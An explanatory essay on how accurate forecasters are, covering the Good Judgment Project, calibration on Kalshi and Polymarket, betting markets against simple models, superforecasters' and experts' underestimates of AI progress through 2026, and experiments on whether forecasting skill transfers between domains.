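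### What training, teams, selection and aggregation added

The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15 people, and to receive an hour of training or none. This makes the effects of training and teamwork easier to separate than in most forecasting studies. Moore and colleagues give the results for all four combinations.

| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
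|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly reduced confidence, while teamwork mostly improved accuracy. The one-hour course taught forecasters to start with how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and beware of overconfidence. Among people working alone, it cut overconfidence by half, and the benefit lasted through the forecasting year. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning but did not have to agree on a number. The teams avoided the groupthink that Moore and colleagues had expected from earlier research, perhaps because members were strangers with no other business together.

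Forecasters' rankings carry over from one set of geopolitical questions to the next. At the end of each year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, in teams with each other. They stayed well ahead on hundreds of new questions the following year, when their results should have fallen back toward the average if their success had been luck. Mellers, Stone and colleagues found similar persistence when they compared the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed. The gap between the two groups, about half a standard deviation, lasted for the rest of the two years.

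Intelligence and political knowledge each correlated with accuracy at about 0.22, so each accounts for about 5% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. The best single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. Their self-rated expertise on a question had almost no relation to their accuracy, which fits Tetlock's earlier finding about experts.

The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues gives average Brier scores of 0.189 for untrained individuals, 0.136 for trained teams and 0.093 for superforecasters. A forecaster would get these scores by always assigning the correct answer a probability of about 57%, 63% and nearly 70%, respectively. We can't attribute all of superforecasters' advantage over trained teams to selection, because superforecasters also worked with unusually able colleagues and put in more effort.

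Aggregation, the combining of many forecasts into one, helps because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. But a plain average tends to be too timid. Suppose five people start from 50%, each finds some evidence, and each arrives at 70%. If they all found the same evidence, the group should say 70%. If they found five independent pieces of equal strength, the group should say almost 99%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. The project couldn't observe how much its forecasters' information overlapped, so it estimated a single exponent $b$ from the data and used it to adjust the average forecast $p$:

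$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{b}$$

With $b = 2$, an average of 70% becomes an adjusted forecast $P$ of about 84%. The project also gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records. Combining forecasts with all three steps did up to 60% better than taking the simple mean of a control group's forecasts.

These adjustments can determine which forecasting method is more accurate. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants to bet in a prediction market or state probabilities directly. Across 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities. After the adjustments described above, the teams' stated probabilities were more accurate than the market prices, especially at the beginning of long questions.

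Mellers and colleagues also report that the project's forecasts were 30% more accurate than those of professional intelligence analysts, some of whom had classified information. Their source is a study of a prediction market inside the intelligence services, so some of the 30% may come from a better way of combining forecasts rather than from better forecasters.

### Politics, sport and weather on the same exchanges

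The tournament had no questions about football or rain, but prediction markets allow a direct comparison between domains. People in these markets trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, and measured how well prices matched outcomes in each domain.

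The measure is a calibration slope, which is nearly the same as the exponent $b$ in the formula above. Le takes the market price as $p$, looks up how often the events happened, and finds the value of $b$ that fits best, after allowing for any general tilt toward "yes" or "no". A slope of 1 means that prices matched frequencies. Above 1, prices were too close to 50%, and below 1 they were too extreme. For example, events priced at 70 cents happened about 83% of the time if the slope was 1.83, and about 64% of the time if it was 0.69.

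| Time before settlement (Kalshi) | Politics | Sport | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 12–24 hours | 1.48 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| 2 days to 1 week | 1.83 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| 1 week to 1 month | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Over 1 month | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.37 |

Sports prices were close to calibrated up to a week ahead. More than a month ahead, they were as underconfident as political prices, even though the rules of sport are equally fixed at both horizons. Across six domains, horizon alone explained 30% of the variation in calibration slopes and domain alone explained 15%. Differences between domains in the effect of horizon explained another 26%.

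Prices in weather markets were too extreme in the last two days of trading. Le suggests that traders overreact to weather forecasts. Professional forecasters gave calibrated probabilities for the same kind of event decades ago, so a closed-rule domain makes good calibration possible but doesn't guarantee it for every bettor.

Prices in political markets were too close to 50% at almost every horizon, whereas Tetlock's experts were overconfident. The two findings are compatible, because overconfident people who disagree can produce a moderate average. Le similarly suggests that committed supporters of opposing candidates bet against each other and keep the price near 50%. This remains a hypothesis, because the data don't identify the traders.

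The results for long horizons look weaker on Polymarket. Beyond a month, the slope for sport was 1.32, compared with 1.74 on Kalshi, and the slope for politics was 1.09, compared with 1.73. Long-range political prices on Polymarket were therefore better calibrated than long-range sports prices. Political prices were still too close to 50% on average on both exchanges, with mean slopes of 1.64 on Kalshi and 1.31 on Polymarket.

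The political trades also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Many political contracts concerned the 2024 US election, and contracts on its individual states tended to succeed or fail together. If most of the favourites win on one night, prices will look too close to 50%, even if they were reasonable beforehand. Kalshi's sports contracts cover thousands of separate games, so their slopes are more reliable.

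### Betting markets against simple models

A calibration slope doesn't show how informative a market's prices are, because even a bookmaker who gives every slight favourite a 55% chance can be well calibrated. To measure that, we need to compare the market's prices with a simple alternative.

Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, did this for more than 7,000 American professional football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. Their crudest football forecast gives the home team the historical average chance of winning, 58%, in every game. Their slightly better model also uses each team's share of wins over its last 16 games, and adds half the difference between the home team's share and the visitors' to the 58%. If the home team has won 75% of its recent games and the visitors 25%, the model gives the home team 58% + 25% = 83%. It uses no information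 about injuries, weather or tactics.

The crude forecast's typical error in predicting the final margin of a game was 14.5 points, compared with 13.7 for the win-loss model and 13.3 for the Las Vegas betting market. The market's error was only 3% smaller than that of the win-loss model, whose formula fits on one line. The researchers' results can also be turned into something like a skill score, with the crude forecast as the reference.

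| | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Football: who wins | 8% | 12% |
| Baseball: who wins | 2% | 3% |
| Films: revenue on opening weekend | 87% | 88% |

For films, the crude forecast is that every film earns the average amount, and the simple model uses the number of screens and web searches. The market is the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people trade with play money. The errors for films are on a logarithmic scale, and even the market was typically wrong by a factor of almost two.

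A more closed domain isn't always more predictable. Baseball is about as closed as a domain can be, but the betting market did only 3% better than always giving the home team a 54% chance of winning. Film revenue depends on taste, publicity and what else opens that weekend, yet two easily available numbers explained most of it.

The gap between the best method and a simple one was small in all three cases, and Goel and colleagues argue that the same may hold in politics. They cite work in which statistically corrected opinion polls predicted election winners better than the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running political exchange. Tetlock's finding that experts forecast less accurately than simple extrapolation fits the same pattern.

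### Is sport designed to be unpredictable?

In 2026 Reeves used the study to argue that the best human forecasters may already be near the limit of what anyone can predict. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander disagreed and gave two reasons for thinking the study makes forecasting look more limited than it is.

Knowing which teams are playing, and how good they are, reduced the error in the predicted margin by 0.8 points. Using the betting market instead of that model reduced it by another 0.4 points. The second improvement is half as large as the first, so if it is negligible, then knowing the teams and their quality also helps little.

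The other is that sport is "optimized against prediction". Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a contest whose result they already knew. Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated their test on the 37% of football games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record. The crude forecast's error rose to 15.1 points, but the win-loss model's error (13.5) stayed close to the Las Vegas market's (13.2), so the market added little to the model even in lopsided games. This doesn't fully answer Alexander, however, since a league that evens out its teams also limits how lopsided its games can be.

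Alexander compares sport with geopolitics. The football market has a Brier score of about 0.21, which is 0.04 better than saying 50% every time. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, do about 0.13 better than 50% on questions that are mostly geopolitical. On this measure, they remove about three times as much uncertainty as the football market does.

A 50% forecast is a poor reference for this comparison when most questions resolve the same way. If 30% of the Metaculus questions resolved yes, forecasting 30% every time would score 0.21, which accounts for 0.04 of the professionals' 0.13 advantage over always forecasting 50%. Their skill score would then be 43%, still far above the football market's 12%. But if only 14% resolved yes, forecasting 14% every time would score 0.12, and the professionals would have no advantage over it.

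A forecaster's score also depends on how many of the questions are easy. Alexander's example of an easy question is whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, to which anyone can give a probability of 1% or less. Suppose half the questions on a site are about this easy, and 2% of those resolve yes. Suppose the other half are as hard as football games. A forecaster who says 2% to the easy questions and does as well as the betting market on the hard ones will score (0.0196 + 0.2116) / 2, or about 0.116. That is 0.13 better than saying 50% to every question, the same advantage the Metaculus professionals have, with no more skill on the hard questions than the betting market has at football.

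The IARPA tournament offers a fairer test because the agency tried to leave out questions whose probability looked lower than 10% or higher than 90%. Trained teams still scored 0.136 and superforecasters 0.093, both well below the football market's 0.21. Part of this difference comes from timing. Football forecasts are made before the game, while tournament forecasters could update until a question closed, and Moore and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as the closing date approached. Alexander is probably right that the average football game is harder to predict than the average tournament question, but nobody has shown that it is three times as hard.

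### Questions that settle within months

Many geopolitical questions are easier to forecast than questions about sport, because governments, borders and alliances usually last from one month to the next, while each football game produces a new result. But the good forecasting results come from a particular kind of geopolitical question. AI Impacts, in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes the tournament's events as generally more than a month but less than a year away. IARPA also insisted on unambiguous rules for deciding the answer.

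In Tetlock's earlier study, as Moore and colleagues summarise it, the experts were overconfident by an average of 12 percentage points, by more than 20 on long-term forecasts in their own fields, and by only about 3 on short-term forecasts outside their fields. The untrained volunteers who worked alone in the later tournament were overconfident by about 4 points. Much of the contrast between the failed experts and the successful volunteers may therefore come from differences in forecast horizon and from specialists' excessive trust in their own knowledge.

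IARPA released the tournament's question about Assad in November 2011, twelve weeks before its deadline. A forecaster who knew little about Syria could have done well by reasoning that few presidents fall in any given twelve weeks, even during an uprising. The governments that paid for the forecasts cared more about whether Syria faced another decade of war, but a four-year tournament was too short to score forecasts about that.

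## How good are forecasts of technology and AI progress?

Superforecasters earned the name for their accuracy on questions about elections, wars and treaties. Since 2022, researchers have also asked many of them about AI, which tests whether their skill transfers. If skill at forecasting politics is general, superforecasters should forecast AI at least as well as AI specialists do. So far they have usually done worse, because they expected less progress than the specialists, who also expected too little.

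### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to a summary Williams wrote with the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast short-run questions accurately tend to hold particular beliefs about long-run dangers such as human extinction. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on those 38.

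Four of these concerned the abilities of AI systems. Three were about benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth was about the year an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that level in July 2025.

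| | Superforecasters' probability for what happened | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even a well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. Over many such questions, the probability they gave to a result at least as good as the real one would average about 50%. Both groups' averages were far lower, and the superforecasters' average was lower still.

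Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering on their own subjects were almost equally accurate, although the experts did better on AI. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In each case the superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. A general caution about new technology would explain both results, though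 six questions are too few to establish it.

Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the third percentile of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough for weak evidence of an advantage over the no-change rule but not over the trend rule.

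Accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks, so readers can't use the short-run scores to decide whose estimate of the danger from AI to trust. The true correlation may be larger, because 38 questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly, which pulls any measured correlation toward zero. More questions will settle in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

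A smaller contest had already shown the same pattern. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also reports that forecasters underestimated progress, but says that experts underestimated it even more.

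### Forecasts made since 2024

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, with 339 experts. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. Both groups expected much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

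In an early LEAP question, experts predicted which scenario panelists will say they are in when 2030 comes. The average expert's 23% for the "rapid" scenario is therefore a prediction of other people's opinions, but Murphy and colleagues described it as the chance of that scenario by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute later corrected its wording, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

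*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared LEAP and other forecasts with 18 months of results. The table adds two figures from the institute.

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 75% in 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average for the panel) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
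| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a human expert | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

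In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought extreme, also did well, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace.

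The company leaders' good result deserves some caution. Panelists had to give numbers for questions someone else had chosen, whereas company leaders make many public statements, and someone must later pick which to score. The leaders also know about unreleased models. Todd had a stake in the outcome as well, because Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. But the article also scores Todd's own forecasts, and most of the ones that missed had predicted slower progress than occurred.

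Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts, and on some questions they now expect faster AI progress than the experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks in 2028, and the median expert in 2030. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, superforecasters had raised their average by 0.39 in nine months and experts by 0.20. Both groups gave an 80% probability that artificial general intelligence will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

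### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest forecasting errors are in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. Many forecasters considered when AI would solve another.

Researchers have surveyed AI specialists about AI milestones for a decade. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists about a long list of them, Alexander recalls in *Through a Glass Darkly*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, machine-learning experts surveyed thought AI was still years from writing a high-school history essay. Todd reports that in December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems.

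Later forecasts were less far off. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, explained his own in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He began with the base rate for the Millennium Prize Problems, which were about a century old on average and of which only one of seven had been solved. He then considered a statement from early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Much of the forecast depended on how far to believe Hassabis. Mayland settled on 40% by 2030, while the median for both experts and superforecasters was about 20%.

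The median forecast from 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the problems that year.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language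 that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

When an event given a 5% chance happens, it favours forecasts that gave it a higher chance. Someone who had said 50% gave the outcome ten times as much probability, so a reader who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now favour the 50% forecast by ten to one. The 5% forecast also looked only a few months ahead, so its failure can't be blamed on distant or unknowable causes. Still, a single such event doesn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since one in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen.

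Because of settlement rules, a forecast's score can fail to reflect how well the forecaster understood AI progress. Mayland read the rules and found that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. A proof from November 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so LEAP's question about 2027 will almost certainly resolve as no. Mayland gave it 2% for this reason and will earn an excellent Brier score, although AI did the mathematics more than a year before the deadline. The Metaculus question has stricter terms, requiring the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so that proof may never count for the Metaculus question.

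### Where forecasters came close

Not every group's forecasts were far too low. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Most respondents had heard of the survey through AI Digest, which ran it. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

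| | Score at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The main failure was Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI suspects that respondents did not extend the existing trend and expected companies to avoid publishing results that might make their models look dangerous.

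These forecasters already expected fast progress, and progress that year was fast, so their accuracy could reflect a lucky prior as much as skill. But within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected them later, which is evidence against optimism alone having produced the accurate median forecasts.

The survey's respondents did less well on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that revenue grew about 4.8-fold during the year, while many respondents had assumed that it would double or triple. They also overestimated public concern, forecasting that 2% of Americans would call technology the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. The median probabilities that OpenAI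 would raise its official risk ratings for its models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for weapons such as pathogens. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, no better than answering 50% to each question.

Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But a forecast of little change is hard to beat, as it was in Tetlock's study.

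Mayland argues that AI's abilities grow quickly but are put to use slowly, since companies must still build things and satisfy regulators. Mayland forecast that driverless cars would make 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the experts forecast 7.3%.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) found a similar split within a single person's forecasts. In January, its author chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, and gave AI roughly an 80% chance of doing each easier task by December and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. By August, mathematics was well ahead of schedule, with several systems earning perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad. Video and logistics were roughly on track, though no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one had managed a child's birthday party. Overall, milestones were arriving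 30–50% faster than forecast. The author notes that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify are also unusually easy for AI, so forecasts that anyone can score may exaggerate how fast AI is progressing on other tasks.

### Why steady growth can look like a jump

A test score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it can't climb by the same number of points for ever. Analysts therefore often convert the share of correct answers $s$ into odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and take the logarithm:

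$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

When log-odds grow steadily, the odds multiply by the same factor each period. Suppose a model starts with 1 right answer for every 99 wrong ones, and its odds triple every six months.

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 45% | 71% | 88% | 96% |
| Gain in points | | 2 | 5 | 13 | 24 | 26 | 17 | 8 |

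A model's test score can speed up even when its ability improves steadily. This happens if the test has a few very easy problems, a few very hard ones and many in between, because the model becomes able to solve most of the middle group within a short period. For example, a score might rise slowly to 8% over the first 12 months and then reach 71% by month 30. A forecaster at month 12 who extended the latest gain of 5 points per half-year would predict about 25% for month 30.

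Todd admits making this mistake and not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The odds calculation gives nearly the same answer at low scores, because doubling a low score roughly doubles the odds. Comparing doublings doesn't work at high scores, since a score of 60% can't double.

The choice of scale also affects which of the 2025 forecasts look close. The SWE-bench forecast was 7 points too high and the OSWorld forecast was 13 points too low, but the errors are about equal in log-odds (0.55 and 0.57), which give more weight to points near the top, where they are harder to gain. On Cybench, forecasters expected log-odds to rise by 1.1, but the actual rise was 2.1.

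The best FrontierMath score was 2% in November 2024, jumped to about 25% within months, stood at about 40% at the end of 2025, and reached 94% by September 2026. A forecaster trying to predict that last figure at the end of 2025 would still have had to choose which trend line to draw through the earlier scores, even after converting them to log-odds.

- A straight line in percentage points, drawn through the 13 months from 2% to 40%, gives 66%.
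- A straight line in log-odds through the same two scores gives 88%.
- A straight line in log-odds that starts after the jump, from 25% a year earlier, gives only 53%.

The middle method comes closest, but a forecaster could reasonably have preferred the last one and treated the jump as a one-off. Choosing between them requires judging what caused the jump.

### When a trend steepens

The Good Judgment Project's course taught forecasters to start from past averages, which usually works in sport. A football team that has won 12 of its last 16 games is probably both good and lucky, and its luck won't last. This approach fails when a streak has a lasting cause.

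Suppose a measure of AI's abilities rose by 8 points a year for several years and then by 15 in the latest year. The next year's gain should be near 8 if the extra 7 points were luck, and near 15 if companies have found a better way to build models. A forecaster who finds the two explanations equally likely should predict 11.5, which minimises the expected squared error but will be wrong in either case. If the faster rate continues for 18 months, the measure will rise by 22.5 points, compared with about 17 under a forecast of 11.5 points a year and 12 under the old average.

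Todd was in this position in early 2025. Progress had sped up in 2024, nobody knew whether the new pace would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends. The faster trend continued, and it had an identifiable cause, since companies had begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many models' results on different tests into a single scale of ability. It uses September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, as the worst possible moment to make a forecast. A straight line drawn then would have only slightly underestimated what followed, so forecasters who missed by a lot could have done better by extending the trend.

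A forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one becomes harder to defend as evidence accumulates. If a fast quarter is three times as likely under the new trend as under the old one, four in a row should move a forecaster from even odds to 81 to 1 in favor of the new trend. Todd had corrected this error by the end of 2025, but the LEAP panel still seemed to be making a version of it in spring 2026. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April, the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time was 1.5 hours. Experts and superforecasters expected about 3.5 hours by December, which implies a doubling roughly every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

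### How many separate failures?

Many forecasts have underestimated AI progress, but many of these misses have the same cause. When AI improves faster than expected, scores in mathematics, programming and reading all rise, and revenue tends to follow. Epoch AI observes that results on its five benchmarks are closely correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability. The misses are therefore correlated too, like the market contracts on individual states in the 2024 US election.

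The persuasion tournament shows how much correlation between questions matters. Superforecasters gave about 20% or less to each of the four AI outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would be this surprised by all four about once in 600 tries. If all four depended entirely on the general pace of AI, it would happen about once in five. The true figure is somewhere in between, but the tournament alone isn't enough to determine it. To estimate how many independent cases a longer list is equivalent to, statisticians divide the number of cases $n$ by $1+(n-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the forecasting errors. Twelve misses with a correlation of 0.7 carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

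Misses from different years are better evidence, because forecasters could see the earlier results and adjust. The forecasts in Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and the 2025 LEAP survey were all too low. If high and low errors were equally likely, three independent rounds would all come out low one time in eight. The contest and the tournament overlapped, so the actual chance is higher than that. The AI Digest survey's median benchmark forecasts, however, were mostly close. The record is evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate AI's abilities, but it doesn't show how large the next error will be.

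AI forecasters provide little independent check on human ones, because they learn from the same articles and trend lines that people read. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year, though some experts deny that the field is an exception. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports several language models' predictions of benchmark scores for 2026 and 2027. All the models predicted gains, but the size of the predicted gains varied widely, most of all for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, when tools are allowed.

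If progress slows in 2027, the same shared cause will make many forecasts too high at once, and the company leaders who now look nearly right will probably have the largest errors.

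## Do people who forecast well in one domain forecast well in another?

Superforecasters have forecast elections and wars better than most people, but have usually done worse than specialists on AI. This doesn't settle whether forecasting skill transfers, because almost everyone underestimated AI and the specialists knew more about it. A cleaner test is to give people who are good at one task a second one and compare each person's two results. Psychologists and economists have run several experiments of roughly this kind, but most changed the type of task, such as from basketball to jars of marbles or from geopolitics to logic puzzles, rather than moving people from one field of real events to another.

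### Racegoers and the stock market

Picking winners at a racetrack requires judging each horse's past times against the conditions in which it ran. A good finishing time means less on a dry track than on a muddy one, and less again if the horse had a clear run along the rail. In *A Day at the Races*, Ceci and Liker found that regular racegoers combined many such variables in complex ways, and that some of them had low IQ scores, so the skill didn't require high intelligence.

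In *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn gave expert handicappers a stock-market problem with the same structure as the one they solved at the track. Their knowledge did not carry over until someone showed them the similarity.

The hint's effect suggests that the handicappers already had a usable method but didn't see that it applied. Outside an experiment, nobody can give that hint, because nobody knows in advance which past cases a new question resembles. A forecaster deciding whether a new war will go like Korea or Vietnam has to work out the resemblance without a hint.

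### Basketball analysts and jars of marbles

*A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (Green, Rao and Rothschild, 2016) reports the most tightly controlled experiment, which involved 165 basketball writers, analysts, commentators and executives at the American sports network ESPN. It used forecasts that an ESPN editor had collected from them between 2013 and 2015 on National Basketball Association playoff series, in which the first team to win four games wins the series. The experts gave one team's chance of winning each of the seven possible games and, from 2014, its chance of winning the series.

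A forecaster's probabilities for the individual games imply a probability for the series, which should match the one the forecaster states. A team with a 60% chance in every game has a 71% chance of winning a best-of-seven series, because luck matters less over a longer contest. Green and colleagues compared the implied and stated series probabilities for each expert and found an average gap of 6.8 percentage points. The average gap was 12.9 points for readers of an ESPN basketball blog, who answered the same questions about two series.

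The gap measures consistency, and a forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. On the 11 games in those two series, the experts' mean squared error was 0.318 and the readers' was 0.341. Both groups would have done better by forecasting 50% for every game. The underdog won both series, so these games are a poor guide to either group's general accuracy.

Six months after the 2015 playoffs, the same editor sent the experts a puzzle about seven jars, each holding 100 black and red marbles. The researchers set the number of black marbles in each jar to match the expert's own earlier forecast for one game. If an expert had given the home team a 65% chance of winning the first game, the first jar held 65 black marbles. The expert had to state the chance that drawing one marble from each jar would produce at least four black marbles. This is the same calculation as the chance of winning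 the series.

Forty-four experts answered at least one matched problem. Their average error was 13.5 points on the marble problems, compared with 6.6 points on basketball problems with the same numbers. Simply answering with the share of black marbles in the first jar would have cut the error to about 9 points. In the last problem, every jar held 95 black marbles. The chance of drawing four or more black marbles was 99.98%, but 60% of the experts answered 95%, which implies a one in 20 chance of failure rather than about one in 5,000.

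Intelligence can't explain the drop, since the same people did both tasks. Lack of effort doesn't explain it well either, because the median expert spent nine minutes on the five problems and the answers improved with repetition. The remaining difference is that the experts came up with the game probabilities themselves in the basketball task, while the researchers supplied the marble counts. People may find it easier to combine numbers they have just produced.

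The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether the same people do best on both tasks. Among the 31 experts who completed four matched problems, the correlation between their errors with basketball and their errors with marbles was only 0.08. Green and colleagues conclude that performance on one task was a poor guide to the other. But with only 31 people, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.28 to 0.42, so the better experts may have remained somewhat better than the rest even though everyone got worse.

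The experts' experience may also have helped them learn. The researchers recruited 124 non-experts through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and set the pay so that this group began at the experts' level. On one question, participants had to pick the jar most likely to decide the contest. The experts went from 35% correct on the first two problems to 56% on the next two, while the non-experts did not improve. This difference would not have appeared in an experiment with a single round. The groups differed in other ways too, so basketball knowledge may not be the cause.

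### Experts in laboratory games

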